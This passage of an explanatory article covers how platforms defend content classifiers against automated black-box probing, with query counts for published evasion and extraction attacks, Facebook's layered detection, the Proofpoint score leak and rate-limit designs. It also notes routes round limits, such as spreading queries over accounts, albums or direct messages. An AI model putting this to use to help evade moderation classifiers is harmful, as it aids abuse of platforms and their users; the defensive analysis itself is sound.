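# Anti-automation defences against bots that repeatedly query a platform to probe a black-box classifier

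## What is black-box probing, and why does it take many queries?

Black-box probing means learning how a classifier makes decisions by sending it many inputs and observing the results. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Online platforms run classifiers over posts, pictures, messages and sign-ups to catch spam, fake accounts and forbidden content, and they keep the workings private. Outsiders can still send the classifier an input, called a query, each time they post or upload something. A classifier that outsiders can query but not inspect is a black box. Anti-automation defences make it hard to send queries in bulk. The main ones are rate limits, which cap how many actions one account, address or device can take in a given time, and automation detection, which tries to distinguish traffic produced by programs from traffic produced by people.

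In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query a system but has little or no other knowledge of it, whereas a white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that a system already offers for normal use.

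If every possible input is a point in a space, the decision boundary separates the inputs the classifier accepts from those it flags. Small edits don't change the label of a picture far from the boundary, but an edit that no human viewer would notice may change the label of a picture close to it. A flagged query is one that the classifier labels as bad, whether or not the label is correct. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give the example of a puppy photograph, which counts as flagged if the classifier mistakenly labels it as bad, while a forbidden picture that slips through counts as non-flagged.

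### What the outsider gets to see

A prober learns more from each query when the service returns more detailed feedback. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes three levels of feedback. Some services return a confidence score for every class. Others return scores for only the most likely classes, which is common among commercial image-recognition services. The most restrictive services return only a label, such as "match" or "no match".

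Probing a classifier takes more queries when the service returns only labels instead of scores. If a service reports that a picture is 93% likely to be forbidden, and 91% likely after a small edit, the prober knows that the edit helped. A service that returns only labels would return "forbidden" both times. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so elsewhere the prober can't tell which edits help. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues recover a rough score from labels alone by measuring how often noisy copies of a picture receive the label that the attacker wants. Each estimate takes a batch of queries, whereas a service that returns scores would provide one in a single reply.

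Platforms that moderate content usually reveal even less. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, someone uploads a picture to a social media site, and the picture either appears or does not. This outcome serves as a label, but a noisier one than a research interface would return, because a post may be removed hours later, or removed because of a user report or a human moderator's decision. The same researchers consider it unclear whether any security-critical system would return confidence scores. Suya and colleagues mention that some attackers get no feedback, such as a malware author who cannot query the victim's scanner before the real attempt.

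### Evasion and extraction

People probe classifiers for two reasons. One is evasion, in which the prober starts with something the classifier would flag and looks for a version that it accepts, usually changing as little as possible so that the picture or message still serves its purpose. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. NIST traces the idea to work from 1988, and to studies from 2004 that demonstrated such examples against the simple classifiers then used in spam filters.

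Extraction, also known as model stealing, is an attempt to copy the model. The prober sends a large set of inputs, records the replies, and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe two measures of the copy's quality. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the substitute and the original agree, whether or not they are right. If the original mistakes a wolf for a dog, a substitute that repeats the mistake has higher fidelity but lower accuracy than one that labels the wolf correctly. Fidelity is more useful to a prober who wants to know where a platform draws its lines, because the prober also wants to learn the original's errors.

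An attacker who wants to evade a classifier only needs to learn the part of its decision boundary nearest to one input, but extracting the classifier means approximating the whole boundary, which takes many more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorted the query budgets into bands that reach a million. An attacker can also use the extracted copy for evasion later, in a transfer attack, because an adversarial example that fools the copy sometimes fools the original too.

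### From one dimension to many

Finding a classifier's boundary takes few queries when its decision depends on only one number. Suppose a spam filter blocks any message whose share of capital letters exceeds a secret threshold between 0 and 1. The prober sends a message with a share of 0.5. If it passes, the threshold lies above 0.5, and the next message tries 0.75. If that one is blocked, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next try is 0.625. Each query halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so after n queries its width is 1/2ⁿ. Ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024. This binary search needs about log₂(1/η) queries to locate the threshold to within η.

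Someone can work out a rule based on a single number by sending about ten messages, and no rate limit that ordinary users would accept could stop them. The case for anti-automation defences therefore depends on classifiers that weigh many numbers at once, which take many more queries to probe.

An image is such a case. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture is a list of 3 × 299 × 299 = 268,203 numbers, and the decision boundary is a surface in a space with that many dimensions. A binary search still works along any one straight line. Debenedetti and colleagues report that many attacks run such a search with a tolerance of around 1/1,000, which again takes about ten queries. But those ten queries find only one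 point on the surface, where the line crosses it.

The prober wants to find the crossing point nearest to the original picture, because it corresponds to the smallest change. Xu and colleagues define f(θ) as the distance from the original picture to the boundary in direction θ, so the task is to find the θ that minimises f(θ). To see how to improve a given direction, the prober could nudge each of the 268,203 numbers in turn and measure the distance again each time. At ten queries per measurement, a single improvement would take about 2.7 million queries. The prober usually needs more than one improvement because the boundary curves.

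Published attacks spend far less because they settle for a rough guess. They try a limited number of random directions, ask for one label in each, and combine the answers into an estimate of which way to move. Xu and colleagues derive how good such an estimate is. If d is the number of dimensions and q the number of random directions, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truly best direction is

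(1/d) × (2(q − 1)/π + 1),

where 1 would mean a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. For a picture of 268,203 numbers and 200 random directions, the value is about 0.0005. To raise it to one half, the prober would need roughly 210,000 queries, all for one step. Attacks work anyway, since many small moves in a slightly better than random direction add up, but the formula shows where the cost comes from. For a given quality of estimate, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

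A prober can use fewer queries by considering only coarse changes to the picture, which leaves a smaller space to search. A prober who has a similar model can also use it to make a starting guess instead of guessing at random. Much of the field's progress since 2018 has come from these two kinds of ideas.

### Query counts of published attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack, the first attack to work from labels alone on modern image classifiers, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods, they write, cut that number by a factor of ten to a thousand. To compare attacks on equal terms, they ran several against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and counted the queries each attack needed to shrink the change to a fixed size.

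| Attack | Measure of change | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 norm, distance 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | l2 norm, distance 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | l2 norm, distance 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | l2 norm, distance 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity norm, distance 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | l-infinity norm, distance 8/255 | 328 |

The Boundary Attack's figure of 4,555 queries is far lower than the older figure of 100,000, probably because it is a median for getting within a fixed distance of the original input, which is easier than succeeding reliably with very small changes. Any query count depends on how small a change the experimenter requires.

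The query count also depends on how the experimenter measures change. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity limit in the table but gives an l2 distance of about 12, over the limit of 10. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an l2 distance of only 1 but is about 32 times the l-infinity limit. The 328 queries for RayS and the 1,752 for HopSkipJump were counted under different measures, so they can't be used to rank the two attacks. HopSkipJump itself needed about twice as many queries under one measure as under the other.

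More recent query counts vary. NIST wrote in March 2025 that recent techniques can evade classifiers with "typically less than 1000" queries. Suya and colleagues mention attacks that often succeed in under 100 when the service returns all its scores. Attacks tend to need more queries when the service returns only labels. In their December 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues allowed their attacks 2,000 to 10,000 queries per picture, and up to 20,000 when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. Against CLIP, a large model that links images with text, their basic method succeeded on 16.2% of pictures after 2,000 queries and on 30.7% after 10,000. When two other models supplied initial guesses, the rates rose to 48.7% and 78.8%. An attack counted as successful only if the typical change per colour value was no more than about 3% of the brightness range.

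The same paper reports that, on an older classifier, HopSkipJump reached a mean l2 distance of 11.65 after 10,000 queries, while the best of the new methods reached 9.91 after 2,000. The new method needed about a fifth as many queries, but it requires suitable models to borrow from. Published query budgets for attacks that see only labels are still mostly in the thousands.

### Do the counts hold against real services?

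Nearly all of these numbers come from models that ran on the researchers' own machines. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue that attacks do worse against cloud services than research papers claim. Earlier studies had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes in how those studies ran their tests.

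Many studies made the mistake of skipping JPEG encoding and feeding raw numbers straight into the model. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept pictures as JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, including part of the attacker's change. Some attacks also produced colour values below 0 or above 255, which real pictures can't contain and real services don't accept. Another mistake was to ignore resizing. Classifiers shrink a large picture before classifying it, and several studies applied their changes after the shrinking, as if the attacker knew the model's input size. A real outsider has to alter the full-size picture, which has more dimensions to search, and shrinking then discards some of the altered pixels.

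*Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022), a longer manuscript on the same work, describes the experiments. The team built an image-classification service, DeepAPI, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and attacked 1,000 pictures, each from a different ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. They ran three attacks both on local models and through the service. The simplest, SimBA, succeeded on only about 5% of pictures in either setting, so its success rate had little room to fall. The Square Attack succeeded less often against the service and used more queries. The Bandits attack, which estimates directions as described above, did significantly worse.

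Time was the other obstacle. A local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second, whereas a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to answer one. On a cloud service, 1,000 queries therefore take between 8 and 33 minutes, and the 100,000 queries in the original Boundary Attack take between 14 and 56 hours. The team spent 120 hours benchmarking three attacks on three models with only 100 pictures.

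Slow replies are a weak protection on their own, however, because an attacker can avoid much of the delay by sending many queries at once, if the service allows it. Cloud services spread incoming requests over many machines. In the same manuscript's tests, Google Cloud Vision answered a single query in about 0.45 seconds and twenty simultaneous ones in about 1.1 seconds. Imagga, another commercial service, showed no such gain and took about 22 seconds for twenty. By working on several pictures at once, the researchers cut their total attack time by a factor of about five.

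The sceptical finding rests mainly on a comparison run on a service that the researchers had built themselves, with three attacks and a cap of 1,000 queries. It is therefore better evidence that the usual laboratory tests overstate how well these attacks work than that commercial services are hard to fool. An earlier study, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), reported bypass rates close to 100% on the detectors of major cloud platforms, with a few thousand queries. Debenedetti and colleagues' results fall between the two. They tested RayS on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of adult content and found it much harder to evade than their laboratory models, presumably because a real service accepts only whole-number colour values. RayS still evaded the detector with 225 queries, but the change to the pictures was visible and about four times as large as in the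 ImageNet comparison. They also note that the few earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems had used only three to five pictures, because every query costs money. The public evidence is thin, but it suggests that probing real services is harder but still possible.

### What probing looks like from the platform's side

Even evasion attacks that need relatively few queries produce an unusual pattern. In an attack at HopSkipJump's median, the prober uploads 1,752 slight variations of one photograph, which an ordinary user would not do. Many of these get flagged, and on some platforms that can lead to the prober losing the account. Extraction takes far more queries, but they may have little in common because the prober wants to cover the whole boundary.

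Both kinds of probing also depend on speed and software. At one upload a minute, 1,752 queries take 29 hours and 100,000 take more than two months, during which the platform may well have retrained the classifier and moved the boundary. At one upload every half second, 1,752 queries take about 15 minutes. An evasion attack also needs a program, because it calculates each new query from the replies to earlier ones, across thousands of colour values. A platform can therefore look for several signs without knowing the prober's intentions: a high number of queries, fast and regular timing, and inputs that resemble one another. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion among the things that hold interactive attackers back in practice. Of these three, rate limits are the one a platform can set directly.

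## Where do anti-automation layers sit in front of a platform's classifier?

At Facebook, a picture or message has to pass an anti-automation check and then other checks before a classifier judges its content. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe the platform's spam detection as a funnel of four layers, with the content classifier last. Spam succeeds only if it gets past all four. Researchers who study probing mostly assume a simpler setup, in which a single classifier accepts any number of queries and immediately shows the sender its decision.

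| Layer | What the platform examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is carrying out the action | Scripts, bots, browser extensions, emulators |
| Access | Whether the actor obtained permission to act legitimately | Fake or compromised accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | How the account behaves over time | Spam, fake engagement, scraping |
| Application | The content itself | Hate speech, terrorism, nudity |

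The automation layer is the most general of the four because it covers both reading and writing, by visitors with or without an account. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it "automatically prevents" black-box strategies that query the system repeatedly over short periods, but they don't define a short period or report how many probing attempts the layer stops. One of the six authors, David Freeman, worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so he was well placed to know the design. But the description only covers what the layer is meant to do, and nobody outside Meta can check how well it works.

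Some anti-automation defences sit outside the automation layer. The paper places rate limits on individual accounts in the activity layer, alongside other checks on how fast an account acts and what mix of actions it takes. Each layer may combine hand-written rules with simple machine learning and deep learning. The automation, access and activity layers consist mostly of well-known security practices, some of which need no machine learning. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack, such as nudity detectors, are used mainly in the application layer.

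Facebook needs that last layer because ordinary users also post forbidden content, and their accounts and habits would not reveal this. If the other layers work well, most of the violations left for the application layer are small-scale and come from real people. Gmail also relies on several mechanisms. The overview *Attacks against machine learning* mentions a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Gmail keeps secret.

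### The path of one upload

Suppose someone wants to know how much of a forbidden picture has to change before Facebook's nudity detector accepts it. They use a script to upload a new version every few seconds from a recently created account. If the anti-automation layer detects the script, it blocks the upload before the picture reaches the nudity detector.

If the script goes unrecognised, the access layer checks the account, since nobody can post without one. If a new account looks suspicious but not enough to block, the access layer can pass a warning to the activity layer. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, a doubtful score from a fake-account detector leads the activity layer to apply a lower rate limit, so the prober's account reaches its limit sooner than a trusted account would. Uploading dozens of near-copies of one picture may also count against the account.

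The application layer classifies the picture only if the upload passes all the earlier checks. A separate response layer decides how to act on any layer's findings. It can ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), or wait and see.

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla wrote that the platform checked every read and write, 25 billion a day and 650,000 a second at peak. About a fifth were writes. Checks that users had to wait for took less than 50 milliseconds.

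The system then updated its records of recent activity. Simple counters, such as the number of times anyone had posted a given link in the past hour, changed within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex summaries took 5 to 10 seconds, and those that needed a whole day's data took up to a day. One upload could therefore almost immediately affect how the platform treated the next. This is awkward for a prober, because the attacks in the research literature are designed for a classifier that stays the same during probing.

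### What a stopped prober learns

When the automation layer stops a query, the prober gets no label for the picture. With enough attempts, the prober may work out roughly how many uploads the platform tolerates, but not which pictures the nudity detector would accept. If the detector were the only defence, the prober would learn from every refusal that the picture was on the forbidden side of the decision boundary.

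The layers don't have to run one after another. In the 2011 system, a policy engine applied all the relevant rules to an action and then selected a response, and a single rule could combine several classifiers. In an example from Stein and colleagues, a private message with at least one link goes to the recipient's spam folder if the fake-account classifier returns a score above 0.41 and the bad-link classifier returns one above 0.74.

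Under this rule, a link that scores 0.9 reaches the inbox if the sender's account scores 0.3 but goes to the spam folder if the account scores 0.5. A prober with the 0.3 account could test any number of links without finding the threshold of 0.74, because no link would trigger the rule. A prober whose account score rose from 0.3 to 0.5 during the test would see the same link succeed and then fail, and might wrongly conclude that Facebook had changed its assessment of the link.

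Layering protects the classifier less well when a query succeeds. If other people can see a post, it has passed every layer, including the content classifier, so the prober knows which side of the boundary it is on. Someone who stays within the limits and behaves like an ordinary user can still collect these answers. The layers in front of the classifier make this slower and more expensive, and they make refusals harder to interpret.

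### Delayed and ambiguous replies

Apruzzese and colleagues call a system like Facebook's an "invisible" machine-learning system. Ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it has reacted to them. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them and has to try many different changes. The same input can also produce different responses at different times, for reasons outside the attacker's control.

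Ambiguous replies disrupt even the simplest probing. Suppose each reply in a ten-query binary search has a 10% chance of being misleading because something other than the content classifier caused it. The chance that all ten replies are right is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Sending each query five times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 92%, but would take fifty uploads instead of ten. This calculation assumes independent errors, which is optimistic for the prober, because once an account looks suspicious, the platform may refuse all five copies for the same reason. The extra uploads also make the account look more suspicious.

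Delayed answers slow the prober, who can't send all ten queries at once because each depends on the answer to the one before. If the platform takes a day to remove a forbidden picture, finding a single point on the boundary takes about ten days.

Stein and colleagues treat keeping attackers in the dark as a goal in itself. They describe the contest between Facebook and its attackers as a cycle of four phases:

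- **Attack:** Facebook has not yet noticed the abuse.
- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, but the attacker has not yet realised it.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has realised and is looking for a way around the response.

During Attack and Detect, only the attacker's resources and Facebook's global rate limits constrain the attacker. Facebook tries to shorten these two phases and lengthen the other two. It lengthens Defense by obscuring its responses. For example, a suspected phishing account still sees the messages it has sent, but the intended victims do not. A prober who relied on the sender's view would wrongly record these messages as accepted, which is worse for the prober than having no answer.

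To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook favours signals that attackers find hard to change. The engineers recall phishers who sent messages with predictable subject lines from compromised accounts. When Facebook filtered on the text, the phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then turned to user reports, signs of unusual obfuscation and the network addresses behind the messages. Rewording messages had taken the phishers almost no effort, but changing addresses required botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxy networks. The engineers say this attack ended, although similar ones kept coming.

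When a platform keeps its detection secret from probers, honest users it flags by mistake get no explanation either. A CAPTCHA or an appeal gives these users a way to regain access, but it also reveals to a prober that some layer has reacted.

### Signals that an account holder can hardly alter

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a later Facebook system that relies almost entirely on signals that are hard to change. DEC looks for abusive accounts that have already passed the checks at registration and login. It does not use "direct features", which belong to the account itself, such as its age or the number of friend requests it has sent. Account holders can control many of these. In an experimental spam detector, for example, one influential feature was whether the user had posted a link. A spammer who discovered this could put the web address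 in a picture instead.

DEC uses more than 20,000 "deep" features, which it calculates from the people and things connected to an account, including its friends, its groups, the devices it uses and other accounts registered from the same network address. A user decides how many friend requests to send but not how many their friends send, and has almost no control over the numbers for friends of friends.

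Unlike a rate limit, this limits probing by making the classifier's inputs hard to change. To find a decision boundary, a prober has to change the input and see whether the label changes, and the average age of one's friends' accounts is much harder to change than the colour values in a picture. DEC also calculates each feature from at most 50 connected accounts or objects and draws a new random sample whenever there are more, so an account's score can change even if its owner has done nothing.

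A prober who loses an account may also be unable to tell from the timing which upload, if any, led to the decision. A user's action can trigger a new classification, but DEC runs the calculation in the background and waits for a cool-down period between classifications. This period grows longer as an account spends more time active on the platform.

DEC's best-known result is an estimated 27% reduction in abusive accounts on Facebook. Reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day for a month and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. The researchers then added the accounts that only DEC had caught, which raised the figure to 5.2%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is 27% of 5.2%. The estimate assumes that the accounts DEC caught would otherwise have stayed active. It covers abuse of every kind, including spam, scams and hijacked accounts, so it doesn't measure how many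 probers DEC stops.

DEC's performance did not decline during the month. Facebook had previously seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, but Xu, Goossen and colleagues report no such case since DEC's launch. They hypothesise that the deep features are the reason. All of them worked at Facebook, some while also holding a university post, and Freeman co-wrote both this paper and the four-layer description, so the two accounts are not independent.

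In a test on accounts that had already slipped past the early checks, DEC still missed half of the abusive ones at a setting where 95% of the accounts it flagged were truly abusive. This was a clear improvement over a model that used only the accounts' own behaviour, which could not reach that precision at any setting.

It is also weaker on accounts with little activity or few connections, because they provide little data to calculate from. The researchers consider this tolerable, since such accounts do little harm to other users. That reasoning fits spam better than probing, because a probing account doesn't need friends or an audience and only has to upload pictures and see how the platform responds.

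Apruzzese and colleagues similarly accept that the activity layer will miss patient, low-volume spammers, who are harder to detect but rare. One of their reviewers objected that a spammer who uploads a picture is doing the same thing as millions of ordinary users. They replied that a single spam post earns very little, so professional spammers have to post in bulk, which looks abnormal. The economics may be different for a prober, who could reuse one successful evasion many times, so slow, careful probing might be worthwhile even though spamming at that pace is not.

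### Meta's more recent figures

Meta's newer publications give large totals for fake accounts and spam but little detail about the layers themselves. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) reports that the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts and 157 million pieces of spam from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and found 99.9% of the accounts and 99.5% of the spam before anyone reported them. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta gave quarterly fake-account totals ranging from 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024.

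The 99.9% is a share of the accounts that Meta removed, so it doesn't reflect fake accounts that Meta never found. In a report on its work against disinformation in Europe, Meta estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the same quarter, up from 4% in the quarter before. Many fake accounts can therefore stay active even when Meta removes enormous numbers of them. The figures don't show how many of the removed or remaining accounts were used for probing.

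The application layer has changed since 2022. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits large language models with a fall in adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of content views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A more accurate content classifier leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, but these figures don't measure how many queries it would take to find one.

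### When the feedback leaks

The email filter made by the security company Proofpoint exposed its classifier's scores in email headers. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model. The copy could then help an attacker write malicious emails that received better scores. The flaw affected Proofpoint Email Protection up to September 2019.

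Proofpoint's software recorded details of its spam scoring in an email's header, the block of technical information that travels with the message, mainly for its customers' own systems to use. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the details could reach outsiders through bounce messages, the automatic replies that report a failed delivery. If a customer had not set the filter to reject mail for non-existent addresses, another mail server further along could send a bounce message that included the scores.

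Someone probing Facebook's classifier gets a late and ambiguous reply, whereas these bounce messages contained a number from inside the filter. An email filter also can't require an account before accepting a query, because organisations need to receive mail from strangers. Once attackers have a good copy of the filter, they can test drafts on it without being affected by a rate limit. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers who found the flaw built a copy and used it to get malicious emails past the live system.

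Proofpoint disputed how serious this was and rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The researchers had copied an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its model in real time and separately for each recipient. A copy of the older engine would not reproduce those adjustments.

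These points make the attack less reliable but don't refute it, because an interim score can still show which words help or hurt an email. In its own severity rating, Proofpoint also marked the flaw as confirmed and the exploit as functional. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST says how many emails the researchers needed, so it's unclear whether a rate limit would have stopped them before their copy of the classifier was good enough.

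MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes the Proofpoint case, lists limits on queries and restrictions on output as separate defences. Limiting queries slows black-box attacks and leaves an attacker with fewer examples for training a copy. Restricting output, for instance by showing fewer results or less precise numbers, makes each example less useful. Proofpoint's remedies restricted output. It advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses at the filter, so that no bounce message would carry the scores, and said they could also remove the header without making the filter less effective.

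## How do rate limits work, and how much do they slow a prober?

Platforms can count actions towards a rate limit in several ways, which differ mainly in how many actions they allow in a short burst. The long-run rate matters more for probing, which can take thousands of queries.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The simplest method is the fixed window. The platform divides time into equal periods, such as half-hours, and counts each account's posts in each period. Once an account reaches the limit, the platform refuses further posts from it until the next period starts and the count returns to zero.

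Resetting the count at fixed times lets an account briefly exceed the intended rate. With a limit of 50 posts per half-hour and a reset at 10:30, an account can publish 50 posts at 10:29 and another 50 at 10:31. Guan (2026) points out in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* that such a burst can reach double the limit. This can overload a server with little spare capacity, but it hardly helps a prober, because the resets never put them more than 100 posts ahead of the average rate, however long they continue.

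With a sliding window, the platform stores the time of every action and, at each new one, counts how many fall within the last half-hour, instead of resetting the count at fixed times. An account that published 50 posts at 10:29 has to wait until 10:59 to post again. The weakness is the memory and processing needed to store and check all these times. Guan calculates that, for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, a sliding window takes up to 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows.

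Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, uses an approximation that needs fewer resources. Desgats explains it in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* with an example where the limit is 50 requests a minute. A visitor made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. The last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

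This estimate assumes that the visitor spread the 42 requests evenly. If all of them came in the last 45 seconds of the previous minute, the true count is 60. Such errors were rare in practice. Of 400 million requests analysed from 270,000 sources, Cloudflare wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003%. Three sources got through at rates less than 15% above the limit.

With a token bucket, each account starts with B tokens, and each action uses one. Tokens are added at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B. If the bucket is empty, the platform refuses the action. The platform can also require several tokens for a resource-intensive action. Guan lists Amazon's API Gateway and the payment company Stripe among the users of this method, which takes as little memory as a fixed window.

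A token bucket suits people who do nothing for hours and then post several times in a row, but a prober can use the same saved-up allowance. The platform also has to choose B and r. Desgats says the average rate and permitted burst of a leaky bucket, a closely related method, are not always easy to set.

None of these methods caps the number of requests an actor can have open at once. A separate concurrency limit does this by adding each request to a list when it arrives and removing it when it finishes. Such a limit would reduce the time attackers can save by sending many queries at once. It is weak on its own, though, because at half a second per reply, an attacker sending one query at a time can still make 7,200 an hour.

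Large services must also count requests across many servers. If two servers both read a counter as 31 and add one, both write 32 and one request goes uncounted. Guan prevents this by having the database read and update the count in a single step, but still accepts some lost counts when part of the network fails, because refusing all legitimate traffic would be worse. A few uncounted requests make little difference to an attack that needs a thousand.

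### How long the queries take

The token bucket gives a simple bound on a prober's speed. In time T, one account can use the B tokens it started with and the rT tokens that arrive later, so it can take at most B + rT actions. With k accounts, the maximum is k(B + rT). A prober who needs Q queries therefore needs at least

T = (Q − kB)/(kr),

or no time at all if the initial bursts already cover Q. For large Q, the burst hardly matters and the time is close to Q/(kr).

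In January 2021, for example, Twitter allowed 2,400 tweets a day, including retweets, and divided them into half-hourly limits. Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026) gives the half-hourly limit as 50, or 100 an hour.

The limit is now much lower. X, formerly Twitter, allows unverified accounts 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, again with smaller half-hourly limits. The same blog dates the change to May 2026, when X revised its help page. The page gives no separate figure for verified accounts, although a later paragraph still mentions 2,400 posts a day.

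The table applies these limits to three of the published query counts, assuming one account and ignoring the initial burst. The 250-a-day column also assumes that the prober can use replies as well as posts and that both go through the same classifier.

| Attack | Queries | At 2,400 a day | At 250 a day | At 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Boundary Attack | 100,000 | 42 days | 400 days | 5.5 years |
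| HopSkipJump (median) | 1,752 | 17.5 hours | 7 days | 35 days |
| RayS (median) | 328 | 3.3 hours | 1.3 days | 6.6 days |

On its own, a limit of 2,400 posts a day would stop old attacks such as the original Boundary Attack, which would take six weeks for a single picture, long enough for the platform to retrain its classifier. The limit would only delay more efficient attacks such as HopSkipJump, which would finish within a day, and RayS, which would finish within an afternoon.

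The new limit is 48 times stricter for original posts, so attacks that took hours would take days or weeks. It doesn't rule out the efficient attacks, especially if the prober has more than one account. If each account were allowed a burst of 50 queries and a rate of 100 an hour, using ten accounts would cut HopSkipJump's time from 17 hours to about an hour and a quarter. RayS would face no delay, because its 328 queries would fit within the ten accounts' initial bursts.

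All these times are minimums, because they assume that the prober posts at the maximum rate day and night, gets each answer immediately and never loses an account. X says its limits are meant to reduce the strain on its systems and avoid downtime, and doesn't present them as a defence against probing.

### Combining short and long limits

MITRE ATLAS advises operators of AI services to combine short-term limits on rates, bursts and simultaneous requests with longer-term quotas. The long-term quota has to be lower than the total the short-term limits already allow over the same period. Twitter used to allow 50 posts per half-hour and 2,400 per day. Posting 50 times every half-hour comes to exactly 2,400 a day, so the daily limit added nothing. A program could easily post at the maximum rate around the clock, which a person can't do.

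If Twitter had kept its limit of 50 posts per half-hour but added a limit of 200 a day, 1,752 queries would have taken almost nine days instead of 17.5 hours. Users could still have posted heavily during a football match. Some commercial services already combine limits in this way. *Pricing4APIs* (2023) describes an entry-level plan from the company FullContact with a limit of 300 requests a minute and four separate quotas.

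The MITRE entry, last revised in July 2026, also tells operators to watch for people who spread requests over many sources, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. It warns that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or run against an offline model.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, suggests a way to choose a rate limit in its guide *Input threats*. The operator estimates how many queries an attack needs, then calculates how long those queries would take under a given limit. In OWASP's example, 10,000 queries at one a minute take about seven days. The guide says that limits slow attacks rather than prevent them, but that a week's delay may be enough, especially if the operator is also looking for attacks.

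### What to count

Counting requests can understate the number of queries, because one request can include many images. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2023 that Facebook users could upload up to 1,000 photos to an album. If a platform counted each album as one action, a prober could make 1,000 queries in a single action. To limit probing, the platform has to count every photo that the classifier classifies.

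Limits on read requests have the same problem, because one search request can return many posts. Older developer documentation from X describes limits on requests per 15 minutes and a separate cap of 500,000 posts a month from search and streaming. A platform can also count bytes to catch large downloads, or count distinct items to distinguish someone who reloads one profile from someone who visits a thousand.

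Mike Clark's *How We Combat Scraping* describes two kinds of limits at Meta. Rate limits cap how often anyone can interact with Meta's products in a given time, and data limits keep people from getting more data than they should need for normal use. Clark was writing about scraping, the automated collection of data from a website or app. Data limits are less useful against someone who probes by uploading pictures, because the prober only needs to learn whether each one was accepted, and a thousand such answers contain less data than a single photograph.

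Clark calls limits "only a first layer of protection". Meta says it can't stop all scrapers without making its products worse for everyone else, because scrapers imitate ordinary use. A scraper or prober can keep querying by staying below any limit that ordinary users would tolerate. Meta therefore also looks for activity patterns typical of programs.

Limits also differ between actions, so a prober's top speed depends on the loosest limit on any route to the classifier. X allows 500 direct messages a day but only 50 original posts a day from an unverified account. If a platform used one classifier for both, a prober could send 500 test inputs a day by message instead of 50 by post.

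### Whom to count against

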